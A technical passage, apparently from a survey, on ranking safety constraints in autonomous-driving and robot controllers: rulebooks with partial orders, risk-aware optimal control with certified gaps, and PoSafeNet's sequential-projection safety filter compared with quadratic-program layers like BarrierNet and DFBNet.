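Each of these four trajectories can be the best under the same ranking of the rules. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car keeps going. If no collision is acceptable even in the worst case, it brakes to a stop, or moves over if the lane tolerance is at least 1 metre. It slows down gently if the risk measure is the worst case, the collision threshold is between 175 and 225, and the lane tolerance is below 1 metre.

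Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going and raises the average collision score from 0.225 to 1.75. A worst-case measure does not reflect this increase, because it depends only on how bad the worst collision would be. Choosing the measures and thresholds therefore matters as much here as ranking the rules. Leaving traffic flow and comfort unranked does not affect the result, because none of the four trajectories is better than another on one and worse on the other.

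Wongpiromsarn also proves a result that can help explain a car's choice. If an alternative has a smaller excess than the best trajectory on some rule, there must be another rule, not lower in priority, on which the alternative has a positive probability of doing worse. An engineer who is asked why the car slowed traffic could therefore point to the lower impact speed if someone steps out. This explanation shows that the choice is consistent with the rulebook, but not that the thresholds were reasonable.

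### A search with a known margin of error

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a policy under such a rulebook. A policy here is a list of numbers that describes the planned path, not a neural network. The algorithm treats the risk calculation as a black box, so it can use a traffic simulator. It assumes only that a known rate, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast risk can change as those numbers change.

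The algorithm first turns the rulebook into a total order and covers the set of policies with boxes. For each box, it calculates the risk of the policy at the centre. If that risk is 3, the Lipschitz constant is 10, and no point in the box is more than 0.1 from the centre, every policy in the box has a risk between 2 and 4. With a threshold of 1.5, every policy in the box therefore has an excess of at least 0.5. The algorithm discards the box if it has already found a policy with an excess below 0.5. Otherwise, it may split the box in two and check each half.

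The best policy found so far gives an upper limit on the smallest possible excess, and the remaining boxes give a lower limit. The difference is the certified gap, the most by which that policy could fall short of the best possible one. The gap is valid whenever the search stops, and under further assumptions it shrinks to zero as the search continues. When the time for a rule runs out, the algorithm keeps every policy that does at least as well on that rule as the best one found, then moves on to the next rule. A hierarchical QP works similarly but has to solve each level fully before it freezes the slack.

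In the main test, a simulated car had to merge between two vehicles on a motorway within 5 seconds. Eight numbers described the car's path. The other drivers varied at random, and some reacted late, weakly or not at all. The rules, in descending priority, were to avoid collisions, not to force the vehicle behind to brake hard, to keep a three-second headway, and to drive comfortably. Collision avoidance, headway and comfort each had two rules of equal rank, such as front and rear headway. All the rules except those for comfort used CVaR.

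The headway rules conflict in this scenario. If the other two vehicles hold their normal speed, they leave the merging car about 71 metres for both gaps combined. That is 4.7 seconds at 15 metres per second, but the rules require six. The conflict disappears because the threshold allows a shortfall of 2 seconds, so a one-second headway is acceptable.

The starting path met the collision and headway thresholds but exceeded the rear-braking threshold by 0.28 metres per second squared. The algorithm removed that excess in 0.66 milliseconds. Each run took about 50 milliseconds and returned the same path, which the algorithm always found within the first 22 milliseconds. These times exclude the simulations needed for the roughly 370 risk evaluations in each run. Wongpiromsarn says that a neural network usually replaces the simulator in practice, so the certificate would apply to the network's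 estimates of risk.

The certificate is exact for rules whose thresholds can be met. An excess can't be below zero, so the gap is zero once the algorithm finds a path with no excess. For the other rules, the gap depends on the Lipschitz constant. Wongpiromsarn estimated the constants from random pairs of paths and increased the estimates by a safety factor. This is sensible, but the certified gap would be too small if risk changed more steeply between the sampled paths than the estimates allow.

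### What a total order decides

The algorithm assumes "without loss of generality" that the rulebook has a total order. Wongpiromsarn cites an earlier proof that every rulebook can be refined into a totally ordered one that contradicts none of its preferences. The best policy under the total order is therefore also unbeaten under the original rulebook, because any policy that beat it under the original would also beat it under the total order.

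So the computation is never wrong under the original rulebook, but it does lose information. In the cyclist example, both a and b are unbeaten, but under a total order the car always takes the same one, so its behaviour doesn't show that the original rulebook left the choice open.

Some unbeaten trajectories also do not win under any linear extension. Suppose the car could cross the line by 10 centimetres and pass 5 centimetres too close, for scores of (0, 1, 0.5). This trajectory beats neither a nor b, and neither beats it. A sensible driver might well prefer it to both. But b scores better on lane keeping and a scores better on clearance, so this trajectory loses whichever rule is ranked second. To choose it, the designers would have to give the two rules equal rank and combine their scores. If they simply added the scores, it would win with the lowest total, 1.5.

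The proof also assumes that the refinement keeps every strict preference, which the motorway test didn't fully do. Wongpiromsarn merged the front and rear headway rules by taking the larger violation. If one path violates both rules by 1 second with no discomfort, and another violates only the front rule by 1 second with slight discomfort, the merged rule scores them equally and the first path wins on comfort. Under the original rulebook the second path wins, because rear headway ranks above comfort. A weighted sum of the two violations would have avoided this. The test had no unranked rules, so it didn't show what happens when a total order settles a question that the authors left open.

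How serious the loss is depends on why the rulebook's authors left the rules unranked. Censi and colleagues say that "good specifications specify little", and they let developers decide details that the rulebook's authors don't care about. If nobody minds whether the car takes a or b, any compatible order will do. The loss is more serious when the authors do care but can't agree, as they might about the safety of property and animals. The preorder looks the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the rulebook whether a missing ranking is a free choice or an unresolved dispute.

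### Who fills in the missing rankings

Censi and colleagues accept that somebody still has to rank the rules in a rulebook before the car can drive. They argue that national or global regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities involving safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then decide the remaining details.

NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They considered only the position of human safety at the top to be settled. An average group would contain about 17 rules, so many decisions would also be about how to weigh violations within a group, and ranking the groups doesn't help with that.

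Rulebooks make these choices easier to inspect. If a regulator publishes a partial ranking and a manufacturer has to disclose its total order, anyone can work out which rankings the manufacturer added. After an accident, investigators could compare the trajectories the car considered under both rankings. This would show whether the car's choice followed from the regulator's public rules or, because those rules left the trajectories incomparable, from rankings the manufacturer added.

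## PoSafeNet: a partial order of constraints built into a neural controller

Developers who used a rulebook had to turn its partial order into one total order before the car could drive. PoSafeNet, which Wong and colleagues describe in a February 2026 preprint, keeps several total orders inside the controller. The designer supplies a partial order of safety constraints, and each of the network's output branches, called heads, follows one linear extension, a total order consistent with that partial order. Training determines which head the robot uses or how to average the heads' commands.

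Wong and colleagues want to avoid both enforcing all constraints uniformly, which can leave no feasible command, and using a fixed priority order, which requires the designer to invent rankings. Their motivating example is a car staying in its lane, where neither the left edge nor the right edge matters more.

### From a partial order to a command

In PoSafeNet's driving controller, avoiding obstacles ranks above staying inside either lane edge, and the two edges are unranked. This partial order has two linear extensions. Written with the lowest priority first, they are:

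- left edge, right edge, obstacle
- right edge, left edge, obstacle

Each head produces its own nominal command from what the robot senses, then corrects it for one constraint at a time. As in the background section, constraint j allows a half-space of commands, A_j(x)u ≥ c_j(x). The correction moves the command to the nearest point of that half-space:

Π_j(u) = u + [max(0, c_j − A_j·u) / ‖A_j‖²] A_j

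If the command already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the formula leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, c_j − A_j·u is the shortfall, and the formula moves the command along A_j just far enough to remove it.

The head applies these projections in the order of its linear extension, starting with the lowest-ranked constraint. A later projection can undo an earlier one, but the highest-ranked constraint's projection comes last, so no other can undo it. A hierarchical QP instead starts with the highest-ranked constraint and prevents lower-ranked ones from undoing earlier results.

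With the robot between the wall (u ≤ 0.2) and the follower (u ≥ 1.2), and the follower ranked higher, the network might propose 0.5 metres per second. The wall projection would lower this to 0.2, and the follower projection would then raise it to 1.2. A hierarchical QP would also command 1.2.

This needs no solver. Each projection takes one dot product and one vector addition, and it returns a command whenever A_j isn't zero. Gradients can also pass through the formula during training, so the network learns with the corrections in place, as it would with a QP layer but with much less computation.

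### Learned tightness

PoSafeNet also learns the gain κ_j in each barrier condition, b_j′ ≥ −κ_j b_j, instead of leaving it to the designer. It trains by imitation, so the gains move towards values that reproduce the expert's commands.

The formula shows when this learning can happen. Raising κ_j by 1 lowers c_j by b_j, so while the projection is correcting the command, the result shifts by

−(b_j / ‖A_j‖²) A_j

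The shift is zero when b_j is zero, so no value of κ_j lets the robot cross the boundary. If the nominal command already satisfies constraint j, the projection leaves it unchanged and that example carries no information about κ_j. After training, each gain is the same in every state.

Learning κ is harmless for a single constraint, because the barrier condition is valid for any nonnegative gain, but with two constraints it can create a conflict. Suppose a car is in the middle of an empty lane, 1 metre from each edge, and drifting left at 1 metre per second. Its command sets its sideways acceleration, so the designer applies the barrier condition twice, as for the acceleration-controlled robot in the background section. If the gain for the left edge is 1, the car must accelerate to the right at no less than 1 metre per second squared. If the gain for the right edge is 0.25, the car can accelerate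 to the right at no more than 0.56 metres per second squared, so no command meets both conditions.

With a gain of 1 for both edges, the second limit would be 3 and the conflict would disappear. The compatibility result from Cohen and colleagues uses the same gains for the upper and lower limits on each quantity. A designer who lets the network learn κ should probably constrain the two gains in each such pair to be equal.

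### Choosing or mixing heads

The number of linear extensions can grow exponentially, so Wong and colleagues limit the number of heads. They include orders that reflect an obvious hierarchy and sample others if necessary. They report little benefit from using more than a small number of heads. For a robot avoiding three unranked obstacles, they used six heads, which is enough for all six possible orders.

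PoSafeNet can combine the heads in two ways. The first is a mixture, a weighted average of the heads' corrected commands:

u = Σα_h u^(h), with α_h ≥ 0 and Σα_h = 1

The second is hard selection, which uses only one head's command. Picking a single head would normally block the gradients, so training uses Gumbel-softmax, which samples heads at random while still letting gradients through.

PoSafeNet's mixing weights are global, and the trained controller uses either one selected head or one fixed mixture. The robot's observations affect each head's nominal command but not the order of the projections, although Wong and colleagues describe the choice between orders as adaptive and based on observations. With hard selection, the deployed robot therefore follows a fixed priority order learned from the training data rather than set by the designer.

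This may be acceptable when nobody cares how two constraints are ranked. But if the designers left them unranked because they disagreed, the ranking now depends on the expert's habits in the demonstrations, and a reader of the partial order can't tell which constraint takes priority.

### Poset-respecting safety

The property that PoSafeNet aims for is called poset-respecting safety (poset is short for partially ordered set). A policy has it if both of these hold:

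- it enforces the constraints one after another, in an order that is a linear extension of the partial order
- it violates a constraint only when enforcing another that ranks strictly above it

Wong and colleagues first state as a corollary that sequential projection has this property for every linear extension, but they overlook unranked pairs of constraints. A linear extension has to put each pair in some order, and the projection for the later constraint can break the earlier one even though the later one doesn't rank higher.

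Their main theorem deals with this by adding a non-interference assumption. For any two incomparable constraints i and j:

if u satisfies i, then Π_j(u) still satisfies i, and the same with i and j swapped

Under this assumption, the theorem has two parts. The first is that a projection can break a constraint the command had satisfied until then only if the projection enforces a strictly higher-ranked constraint. The enforced constraint can't rank lower, because lower-ranked constraints came earlier, and it can't be incomparable, because of the assumption.

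The second claim is that if every head's command satisfies all the constraints that have nothing ranked above them, so does any weighted average of the commands. This holds because a half-space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Without the non-interference assumption, the only remaining guarantee is that the command satisfies whichever constraint came last. This is useful when a single constraint ranks above all the others, because it then comes last in every head. Obstacle avoidance would hold even in a genuine conflict with the lane edges, and mixing the heads wouldn't change that. The guarantee assumes that A_j isn't zero and that the actuators can deliver the command.

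### When non-interference holds

Suppose the command satisfies constraint i, and the head now projects it onto constraint j. The value of A_i·u changes by

(shortfall of j) × (A_i·A_j) / ‖A_j‖²

If A_i·A_j is zero or positive, A_i·u can't fall, so constraint i stays satisfied. Wong and colleagues give this as a sufficient condition. The two vectors are then at most 90 degrees apart, so a correction for one constraint never works against the other.

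They also give two conditions under which to expect it. First, moving away from one hazard should not bring the robot closer to the other. Second, the command should affect the robot's position about equally in every direction, so that the angles between the directions of escape carry over to the space of commands. The second condition holds exactly for a robot whose commands set its velocity directly and, they say, roughly for many robots with a motor for every joint.

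The condition has a consequence for the whole approach. Suppose A_i·A_j ≥ 0 for every pair and no A_i is zero. Consider the command u = tΣA_j, where t is a positive number. For each constraint i,

A_i·u = t(‖A_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} A_i·A_j) ≥ t‖A_i‖²

The terms in the inner sum are all nonnegative, so dropping them cannot increase the result. If t is at least as large as every c_i/‖A_i‖², the command satisfies all the constraints. Without actuator limits, the feasible set is therefore never empty, and uniform enforcement would also have succeeded.

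For example, the constraints u₁ ≥ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≥ 3 have vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot product is 1. The larger of 1/1 and 3/2 is 1.5, which gives the command 1.5 × (2, 1) = (3, 1.5). This command satisfies both constraints. Starting from (0, 0), a head that projects on the first constraint and then the second returns (2, 1). The opposite order returns (1.5, 1.5). Both commands are safe, so the order affects only how far the controller departs from the nominal command. The ordinary QP also returns (1.5, 1.5), the nearer of the two.

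The same conclusion follows from non-interference itself, even where the sufficient condition fails. If all the constraints are incomparable and no projection can break an earlier constraint, one pass through the list produces a command that satisfies every constraint, so the feasible set is not empty.

So for incomparable constraints, the guarantee covers only cases without conflict. It doesn't determine what the robot should do when two such constraints can't both hold, which is the problem that motivated a partial order. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper's appendix, where they write that the designer must order or aggregate constraints that push the command in opposing directions.

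This changes the meaning of "incomparable". In a rulebook, two rules are incomparable if nobody has ranked them, whether or not they ever conflict. In PoSafeNet's theory, a designer may leave two constraints unranked only if correcting for one doesn't break the other. The designers of the car in the background section never ranked lane keeping against passing clearance. They would have to do so before the theorem applied, because the two constraints conflict on a narrow road.

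### Lane edges and joint limits

The two edges of a lane fail the sufficient condition. The left edge limits acceleration to the left and the right edge limits acceleration to the right, so their vectors are exact opposites and their dot product is always negative. The same is true of the upper and lower limits on the angle between the two links of PoSafeNet's robot arm. The arm's command consists of two joint accelerations, u₁ and u₂, and the limits have the vectors (−1, 1) and (1, −1), whose dot product is −2.

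Non-interference can still hold for such pairs. Opposite half-spaces that overlap form a strip, with each constraint setting one edge. Projection moves a command outside the strip to the nearer edge, where it also satisfies the other constraint. The strip exists as long as the upper limit is above the lower one, which Cohen and colleagues proved for paired limits with shared gains.

For two half-spaces with nonzero vectors, non-interference holds exactly when the vectors' dot product is zero or positive, or when the vectors point in opposite directions and the half-spaces overlap. If the angle between the vectors is strictly between 90 and 180 degrees, some command on the edge of one half-space will leave it when projected onto the other.

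When the limits do form a strip, projecting onto the left edge and then the right gives the same command as the reverse order, because at most one of the two corrections changes the command. Two heads that differ only in this order can therefore act differently only if they have learned to output different nominal commands. In both the driving and the arm controller, opposite limits of this kind are the only pairs that the partial order leaves unranked.

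Wong and colleagues say that their navigation and arm tasks meet the sufficient conditions but that the driving task may not, so they describe the driving task's safety results as empirical. For the arm, the dot product is negative, so the guarantee depends on the strip argument.

### A violation that wasn't necessary

Among the contributions that Wong and colleagues list is that the controller violates lower-priority constraints "only when necessary" to enforce higher-priority ones. A small example shows that sequential projection doesn't achieve this. Let the command have two components and start at (0, 0), with these constraints:

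- Constraint 1: u₁ ≥ 1
- Constraint 2: −u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1

Their vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so the dot product is −1. Projecting onto constraint 1 moves the command to (1, 0). Constraint 2 is now short by 2, and since ‖A₂‖² = 2, the correction adds (−1, 1). The result is (0, 1), which undoes the first correction completely.

In the opposite order, projecting onto constraint 2 gives (−0.5, 0.5), and projecting that point onto constraint 1 gives (1, 0.5), which violates constraint 2.

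| Method | Command | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project on 1, then 2 | (0, 1) | short by 1 | satisfied |
| Project on 2, then 1 | (1, 0.5) | satisfied | short by 1.5 |
| Equal mixture of the two | (0.5, 0.75) | short by 0.5 | short by 0.75 |
| Ordinary QP | (1, 2) | satisfied | satisfied |

The command (1, 2) satisfies both constraints, but neither projection order reaches it. If the two constraints are incomparable, the theorem doesn't apply, because non-interference fails. If the designers rank constraint 2 strictly above constraint 1, no incomparable pair remains and the theorem applies, but the controller returns (0, 1), which violates constraint 1. This counts as poset-respecting because the projection that caused the violation belongs to a higher-ranked constraint. A hierarchical QP with the same ranking would need no slack at either level and would return (1,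 2).

The theorem therefore identifies which projections could have broken a constraint, but it doesn't show that the violation was unavoidable or as small as possible. The current version of the survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) covers PoSafeNet and describes it as "provably preserving priority semantics". That is accurate if "priority semantics" means the definition above, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the controller violates a constraint only when that is unavoidable.

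As on the track, breaking a barrier condition doesn't immediately break the constraint behind it, and the robot may recover at a later step if the angle between the constraints changes. But the controller gives no warning, because sequential projection always returns a command, whereas a QP solver reports a failure when it finds no solution. Checking the command against all the inequalities afterwards would take very little time.

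### Finding the command that works

The error comes from making only one pass. If the head in the example makes more passes, the second ends at (0.5, 1.5) and the third at (0.75, 1.75). The shortfall on constraint 1 halves each time, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the command approaches (1, 2). Each extra pass takes as much computation as the first, and the number needed grows as the two vectors get closer to opposite.

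A formula can also give the answer directly. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, considers correcting the command for all the violated constraints at once, by finding the nearest command that meets each of them with equality. In the example, this gives (1, 2) in one step, with a correction of 3 times the first vector plus 2 times the second.

Goel proves that the corrected command is the one the QP would return if and only if it satisfies all the constraints, including those the original command didn't violate, and none of the multipliers (3 and 2 here) is negative. The proof assumes that the vectors of the violated constraints are linearly independent. Even if the original command violates only one constraint, the correction can push the command out of another constraint's half-space when the two constraints' vectors have a negative dot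 product, as in PoSafeNet's sequence.

If either test fails, Goel's method tries other sets of constraints until one passes both. With a two-component command, no set needs more than two constraints, so three constraints give at most seven sets to try, including the empty one. For three obstacles, PoSafeNet's six heads make 18 projections per command, but each head also has its own nominal command, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable.

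The search assumes that a feasible command exists, so it doesn't address priorities. But if every set fails, no feasible command exists. A designer could therefore run the exact method first and use a priority order only when the constraints conflict. For robots with many joints and hundreds of constraints, there would be too many sets to search, and a QP solver would be the better choice.

Other engineers also use sequential projection but claim less for it. In *Decentralized Geometric Control for Cable-Suspended Payload Transport with Adaptive Mass Estimation*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones carrying a 3-kilogram load on cables. Each drone corrects its own thrust by projecting in a fixed priority order. From most to least important, the constraints are cable tension, cable angle, tilt, swing and distance to other drones. Tension ranks highest because a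 drone loses control of the load as soon as its cable goes slack.

Hajieghrary and colleagues say that this matches a QP, and that their formal bound applies, only when at most one constraint is active. When several are active, they promise only that the projection respects the priority order. They consider a single active constraint the usual case, since the filter changes nothing in normal flight and acts mainly in sharp turns. In the simulation, the lowest-ranked constraint required the drones to stay 0.8 metres apart, but they came as close as 0.67 metres. The cables also exceeded their angle limit in sharp turns. The filter used a simplified model of the cables, so the projection method may not have caused either violation.

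### What mixing does

The equal mixture in the example violates both constraints, although each head satisfies one of them. An average of two commands is safe if both lie in the same feasible set. Here each head's command lies outside a different half-space, and the midpoint lies outside both.

Wong and colleagues warn that a mixture preserves safety only if all the heads' commands lie in a common feasible set or the incomparable constraints don't conflict. Otherwise, they call it a heuristic for improving performance, with no formal guarantee. They say hard selection is always safe because it follows one linear extension. That claim is too strong for incomparable constraints at an obtuse angle, since either head in the example breaks a constraint that nobody ranked below the other.

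*ABNet* (2024), an earlier multi-head controller, addresses the same difficulty differently. Each head contains a differentiable safety filter and can learn to be more or less cautious. The design links the heads so that the fused command keeps each head's safety property. No head follows a priority order, so averaging doesn't combine commands that drop different constraints. But each head enforces all the constraints equally, so its feasible set is empty if they conflict.

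On the track, PoSafeNet's mixture turns out to be something familiar. Suppose the designers leave the wall and the follower unranked. A head that enforces the wall last commands 0.2, and a head that enforces the follower last commands 1.2. With a weight of α on the first head, the mixture is

u = 0.2α + 1.2(1 − α)

This is the same weighted average that penalised slack gave, with α in place of p_w/(p_w + p_f). Equal weights again give 0.7. In this conflict, mixing two priority orders is equivalent to uniform enforcement with slack, except that training sets the penalties. Hard selection gives 0.2 or 1.2, the same as ranking the two constraints.

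Training sets the weights by minimising the average difference between the controller's commands and the expert's over all the data. If conflicts are rare in the demonstrations, ordinary driving will largely determine α, and the robot will use the same α when constraints conflict.

### A fixed order in a changing state

A partial order is fixed by the specification, but the vectors A_i change as the robot moves, so two constraints that a designer could safely leave unranked in one state may interfere a second later.

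PoSafeNet's navigation robot shows how. Its command consists of a turning rate and an acceleration, and for each circular obstacle b is the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius. Suppose the robot drives at speed v towards a gap, with one obstacle centre a distance w to the left of its path and another the same distance to the right. Both centres are a distance a further along the path. Differentiating b twice gives

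A_left = (−2vw, −2a) and A_right = (2vw, −2a)

A_left·A_right = 4(a² − v²w²)

The first component of each vector gives the direction to turn, and the second represents braking. While the gap is far ahead, a is large and braking helps with both obstacles, so the dot product is positive. As the robot enters the gap, a shrinks and steering matters more. The robot then needs to turn right to avoid one obstacle and left to avoid the other.

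With w = 1 metre and a speed of 1 metre per second, the dot product is negative when the centres are less than 1 metre ahead. At 3 metres per second, it is negative when they are less than 3 metres ahead. The directions away from the two obstacles are at right angles when a = w, whatever the speed. So at 3 metres per second, when the centres are between 1 and 3 metres ahead, those directions agree but the commands conflict. The condition that the command act equally in all directions does not hold here, because turning has a stronger effect at higher speed.

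Whether this matters depends on the obstacles and the path. A robot that passes all three obstacles on the same side may never reach such a state, but one that drives between two of them might. No single order would then be right throughout, because the constraints need a ranking in the gap but not on the approach. The robot team that ranked its conflicts by urgency recalculated the order at each step for this kind of reason, but PoSafeNet can't do that because its weights are global.

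The vectors A_j can also be close to zero. The length of each correction is the shortfall divided by ‖A_j‖, so if the command has little effect on a constraint, the projection produces a very large correction. With a shortfall of 1 and ‖A_j‖ = 0.1, the correction has length 10. If the navigation robot is standing still with an obstacle directly beside it, A_j is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

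The projection formula doesn't account for actuator limits, so it can return a command larger than the motors can deliver. The simplest remedy is to clip each component to its range afterwards, but this can violate a constraint that the robot could have satisfied. Suppose both components must stay between −1 and 1, the constraint is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1.8, and the nominal command is (1, 0). Projection gives (1.4, 0.4), and clipping the first component to 1 leaves (1, 0.4), which adds up to only 1.4. A QP that included the limits would have returned (1, 0.8), which satisfies both the constraint and the limits.

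A designer can instead add the limits to the partial order as top-ranked constraints, as was done with the maximum steering angle in the steering controller. The head projects onto them last, so the motors can always carry out the command. In this example the result is still (1, 0.4), because projecting onto the limits last has the same effect as cutting the command back. Under the theorem, breaking the safety constraint is legitimate here because a higher-ranked constraint overrides it.

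## PoSafeNet against quadratic-program layers: navigation, a robot arm and driving

PoSafeNet's theorem covers unranked constraints only if correcting for one never breaks another, so experiments are needed to show how the controller handles a real conflict. Wong and colleagues tested it in simulation on three tasks, comparing it with controllers that solve a quadratic program (QP) inside the network and enforce all the constraints together.

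### A QP as a network layer

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, made the safety filter the last layer of a neural network. The layer solves

minimise ½uᵀHu + Fᵀu subject to A_j(x)u ≥ c_j(x) for every constraint j, and u within the actuator limits

The earlier layers output H and F, which determine the command the quadratic program would return without constraints, −H⁻¹F. They also output the gain in each barrier condition, so these gains can change with what the robot senses, unlike PoSafeNet's.

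Training such a network requires the derivatives of the QP's solution. The solution satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system that can be solved for the derivatives.

With one constraint, we can do this by hand. Suppose the velocity-controlled robot is 2 metres from the wall, the network prefers 2 metres per second and κ is 0.5. The layer outputs the limit κd, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre per second. A small change in the preferred speed has no effect, but raising κ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02 metres per second. If the expert drove at 1.5 metres per second in this state, training raises κ towards 0.75.

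DFBNet comes from *Safe Optimal Control Using Stochastic Barrier Functions and Deep Forward-Backward SDEs* (Pereira, Exarchos and colleagues, 2020). It also solves a QP inside the network, but training can't adjust the gains. Pereira and colleagues trained their controller to minimise a cost function under random disturbances, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated car. Wong and colleagues trained all their controllers by imitation, so they presumably borrowed DFBNet's safety layer but not its training method.

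ABNet averages the commands of several BarrierNet heads and keeps their safety property. If two heads have gains of 0.5 and 1.5 at the wall, their commands are at most 0.5d and 1.5d. Their equal average is then at most 1.0d, so it satisfies the barrier condition for the average gain.

When the constraints conflict, a QP layer has no solution to output or differentiate. Wong and colleagues therefore tested the QP methods without slack and with one slack setting on the first two tasks.

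### Navigation past three unranked obstacles

A wheeled robot had to drive to a goal past three circular obstacles of equal priority. The controllers learned from 184 recorded trajectories. The test had 100 runs, made by repeating 24 new episodes with random noise. The comparison included an ordinary network with no safety layer. A negative obstacle margin means the robot entered an obstacle.

| Method | Runs with a command at every step | Smallest obstacle margin | Average final distance to goal | Time per run |
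|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 100% | −81.00 | 26.57 | 0.03 s |
| DFBNet | 78% | −80.78 | 19.43 | 5.52 s |
| DFBNet with slack | 100% | 0.14 | 15.40 | 6.57 s |
| BarrierNet | 44% | −43.99 | 7.81 | 7.09 s |
| BarrierNet with slack | 83% | −0.00002 | 14.05 | 7.54 s |
| ABNet | 35% | −61.28 | 13.14 | 36.37 s |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 100% | 1.63 | 12.41 | 1.51 s |
| PoSafeNet, hard selection | 100% | 0.00 | 10.95 | 0.28 s |

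PoSafeNet scored 100% in the first column by design, because sequential projection always returns a command. The network with no safety layer also scored 100%, even though it drove through obstacles. The margins are better evidence, and PoSafeNet's never fell below zero. Wong and colleagues describe them as strictly positive, although the table gives 0.00 for hard selection.

DFBNet with slack also returned a command at every step and avoided every obstacle. Its mean squared error against the expert's path was 0.025, compared with 0.020 for hard selection and 0.029 for the mixture. DFBNet kept further from the obstacles on average and finished further from the goal. PoSafeNet's clearest advantage was speed, since DFBNet took about 24 times as long as hard selection.

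The table's row for ABNet with slack is blank. According to a footnote, ABNet without slack failed to converge in training, but the table gives results for that version, so the footnote probably names the wrong one.

### Why the QPs failed

The expert's commands in this task came from a QP that enforced all three obstacle constraints together. So in every recorded state, some command satisfied all three, at least with the expert's gains. The test failures must have another cause, and several are possible.

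The learned gains may have created conflicts, as unequal gains did for the drifting car. DFBNet, whose gains are fixed, failed in 22% of runs and BarrierNet failed in 56%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

As noise and imitation errors accumulate, the robot may also have reached states that are not in the expert's recordings. If it enters a gap faster than the expert did, it may face a real conflict between constraints. If it has already entered an obstacle, the barrier condition requires it to retreat, which makes a conflict with the constraints for other obstacles more likely.

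Actuator limits could matter too. BarrierNet's original QP includes them, but PoSafeNet's projections don't. Wong and colleagues don't say whether the QPs in this test included them. If they did, the QP layers solved a harder problem than PoSafeNet did.

ABNet had more opportunities to fail, because it needs a solution from each of its five heads at every step.

Some failures were probably numerical. Wong and colleagues count a run as infeasible whenever the safety layer returns no command, including when the solver is unstable. BarrierNet failed in 17% of runs even with slack. If every safety constraint had slack, each of those QPs had a solution that the solver didn't find. The same may have happened in some runs without slack.

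Wong and colleagues also say that the navigation task meets their theorem's sufficient conditions, which guarantee a non-empty feasible set when there are no actuator limits. So either the robot reached states where those conditions fail, or the QPs failed for a reason other than conflicting obstacle constraints. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often those constraints conflicted. Rerunning the failed steps with an exact method, such as Goel's, would show which failures were real conflicts.

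### An arm with joint limits above obstacle avoidance

The second task used a two-link arm whose hand had to follow a path and avoid a circular obstacle. The angle between the links had to stay within set joint limits, which ranked above obstacle avoidance. The controllers learned from 160 trajectories by an expert that avoided the obstacle but ignored the joint limits. Copying the expert could therefore teach a controller to break the higher-ranked constraint.

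The table covers 100 noisy runs. The joint violations are presumably in radians.

| Method | Runs with a command at every step | Largest joint violation | Smallest obstacle margin | Average final distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 100% | 0.198 | −12.04 | 0.70 |
| DFBNet | 100% | 0.326 | −14.99 | 2.53 |
| DFBNet with slack | 100% | 0.00005 | −14.84 | 2.29 |
| BarrierNet | 100% | 0.251 | −9.63 | 0.67 |
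| BarrierNet with slack | 100% | 0 | −4.07 | 0.41 |
| ABNet | 76% | 0.838 | −14.35 | undefined |
| ABNet with slack | 84% | 0.837 | 31.03 | 9.48 |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| PoSafeNet, hard selection | 100% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

PoSafeNet was the only method that satisfied both constraints in every run. BarrierNet with slack also stayed within the joint limits and finished closer to the target than hard selection, but the robot's hand entered the obstacle. DFBNet with slack violated the joint limits by a negligible amount, but its obstacle margin was negative even on average.

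ABNet with slack stayed clear of the obstacle but ended far from the target. Without slack, its mean squared tracking error reached about 10¹¹⁶, which means the simulation had broken down numerically. Neither result shows much about how ABNet handles conflicting constraints.

The results for DFBNet and BarrierNet without slack are harder to explain. Their QPs had a solution at every step, yet the arm exceeded its joint limits by 0.33 radians (19 degrees) with DFBNet and 0.25 radians (14 degrees) with BarrierNet. Conflicting constraints can't have caused this, because a solved QP with hard constraints satisfies every barrier condition.

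One possible cause is the time between control steps. *ABNet* attributes some crashes in earlier driving tests to this, together with badly learned gains. The robot at the wall, for example, drives at κd. If it holds that speed for a step of length Δt, it covers κdΔt, so it hits the wall before the next step if κΔt is more than 1. Training on an expert that ignores the joint limits could push BarrierNet's gains for those limits too high. This wouldn't explain DFBNet's violations, because DFBNet's gains don't change in training.

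Noise may also explain some violations, since even a perfect QP can't prevent all of them if noise disturbs the commands after the safety layer has corrected them. Wong and colleagues call the noise in the navigation task observation noise, but their appendix gives its size for both tasks as 10% of the scale of the control input, so it isn't clear which signal they disturbed.

PoSafeNet met both constraints throughout, so it never had to violate the lower-ranked obstacle constraint to satisfy the joint constraint. A QP layer that worked properly might also have met both.

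### Driving from camera images

The third task was driving, with obstacle avoidance ranked above the constraints for the two lane edges, which were not ranked against each other. The network received images from a front camera and commanded the steering rate and acceleration. It learned from about 400,000 images paired with commands from a model predictive controller. The simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real driving.

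Each test run had two obstacles, both within 1.5 metres of the lane's centreline. The first was 20 to 30 metres ahead of the car, and the second was 30 to 40 metres beyond the first. The car often had to leave its lane to get past, so the ranking affected the outcome in this task. Wong and colleagues claim only empirical safety for this task.

The next table reports 100 runs. A negative lane margin means that the car left its lane.

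| Method | Crashes | Time outside the lane | Worst lane margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 85% | 2% | −1.90 |
| DFBNet, all constraints | 0% | 38% | −2.62 |
| DFBNet, obstacles only | 0% | 38% | −2.78 |
| BarrierNet, all constraints | 100% | 0% | 0.07 |
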